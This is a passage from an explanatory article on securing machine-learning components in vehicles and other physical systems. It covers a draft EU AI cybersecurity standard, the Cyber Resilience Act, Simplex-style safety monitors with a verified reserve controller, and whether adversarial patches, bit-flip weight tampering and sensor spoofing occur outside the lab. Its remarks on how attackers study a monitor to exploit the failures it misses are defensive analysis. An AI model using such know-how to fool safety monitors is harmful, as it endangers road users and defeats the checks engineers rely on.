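More detail may come from a draft European standard, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which has been released for consultation. It has sections on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks. Developers would have to identify the relevant attacks, state what they assume the attacker knows, and set acceptance criteria for their tests. If the EU formally adopts the standard as a way to meet Article 15, products that follow it will be presumed to comply with the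 parts of the law it covers. Publication is planned for January 2027.

The draft's definition of model poisoning includes deliberate changes to a model's parameters, so a bit-flip attack on the weights would probably count. But the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, including the security of the underlying computing infrastructure, so a manufacturer might have to treat the flipped weights as an AI problem and the vulnerable memory as an ordinary security problem. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk, and lets developers use other measures if they can justify them.

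### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital parts, such as security cameras and industrial controllers. It exempts cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. These include protecting software and data from unauthorised changes and providing security updates.

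Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. The act defines a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. This limit matters because every ordinary image classifier has adversarial examples, and a very strict reading could keep all such classifiers off the market. A perturbation that works only when somebody feeds altered pixels straight into the network may not count as exploitable, but a printed patch that works when viewed from a moving car probably would. Manufacturers will need physical tests to tell the two apart.

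A high-risk AI product that meets the act's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection. Signed updates and encrypted storage alone should not be enough to qualify, because they don't protect against adversarial patterns.

### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody can prove that a large network is always right, but engineers can limit the harm when it is wrong. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller operates the machine most of the time, and a much simpler one, which engineers can verify mathematically, is ready to take over. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

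For braking, the monitor can use the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres to stop. If an obstacle is nearly that close and the learned controller has not braked, the simple controller brakes instead, which requires no proof about the network.

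The weakness is that the monitor has to detect the obstacle. If it gets its distances from the camera that missed the trailer, it misses the trailer too and never switches. Switching late also reduces the benefit. If the monitor reacts only when the trailer is 15 metres away, the car hits it at about 35 km/h.

Hawkins suggests rejecting pictures that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of a damaged camera, and using the rejection to trigger a safe state. This would catch many accidental failures, but a sharp picture of a trailer with a printed panel would pass every check.

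A monitor with its own radar would be much better. According to Zhang and colleagues, hiding an object from a radar means saturating the radar with strong signals, which becomes harder with distance. The attacker would have to do this as well as fool the camera, and the monitor could treat a saturated radar as a fault. Because this is a form of sensor fusion, designers should avoid sharing power lines or software between the monitor and the part it checks where possible.

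Like the other detectors, a monitor that detects 99% of random failures may still miss an attack, because an attacker who can study the monitor will look for a failure in the 1% that it misses.

A takeover by the reserve controller can be dangerous too. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and a drone cannot simply stop in the air. An attacker may even want to trigger the takeover. Designers therefore need to test how the machine behaves afterwards. Feng and colleagues propose injecting faults and measuring how often the machine recovers by itself and how long it takes.

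### From the laboratory to the street

Researchers carried out the attacks on learned components that earlier sections describe, usually on equipment they owned or rented. Their experiments, some of them on finished products, show that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals or hostile states carry them out.

Related attacks happen outside the laboratory. Crews of ships and aircraft regularly report jammed satellite navigation signals or false positions, especially near conflict zones. For years, owners of games consoles have bought small chips that disturb the processor at the right moment so that it runs unauthorised software. These cases show that people use signal injection and fault injection when they have a reason to, but the targets were conventional receivers and start-up code rather than learned components.

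Protesters in San Francisco came closer to attacking a learned system in 2023, when they stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on the bonnets. They needed no model, gradient or special equipment. Stopping is a reasonable response when a car cannot interpret its surroundings, but it was also what the protesters wanted.

Sceptics can also cite the cones as evidence. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. This takes less skill than calculating a sticker and also fools human drivers. Many of the other attacks need costly equipment, a very short range or days of preparation on an identical device. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a successful attack on one component may not make the vehicle do anything dangerous.

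The reply is that much of the cost arises only once. After somebody has designed a pattern for a popular camera, others can print it for almost nothing. A missing sign is also easy to notice and replace, while a sticker that looks like graffiti may stay up for weeks because people still read the sign correctly. Costs can fall quickly, as they did for Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards. The argument about cost also largely doesn't apply to those attacks, because they need no physical access.

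The sceptics currently have the better case on roadside attacks meant to cause crashes, since cruder methods are available and more reliable. Their argument is weaker when the attacker wants something a crude method cannot provide. For example, a thief who wants a camera to overlook him would gain little by smashing it if that sets off an alarm. Their argument is also weaker when the attacker wants to steal a valuable model or tamper with a model file before deployment.

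Manufacturers could also make it easier to find out how common such attacks are. A missed trailer looks the same in an accident report whether the cause was glare, a flipped bit or a printed panel. If the car kept the raw camera frames from the last few seconds before a crash and a hash of the model's weights, investigators could look for an adversarial pattern in the frames and check whether the model had changed.
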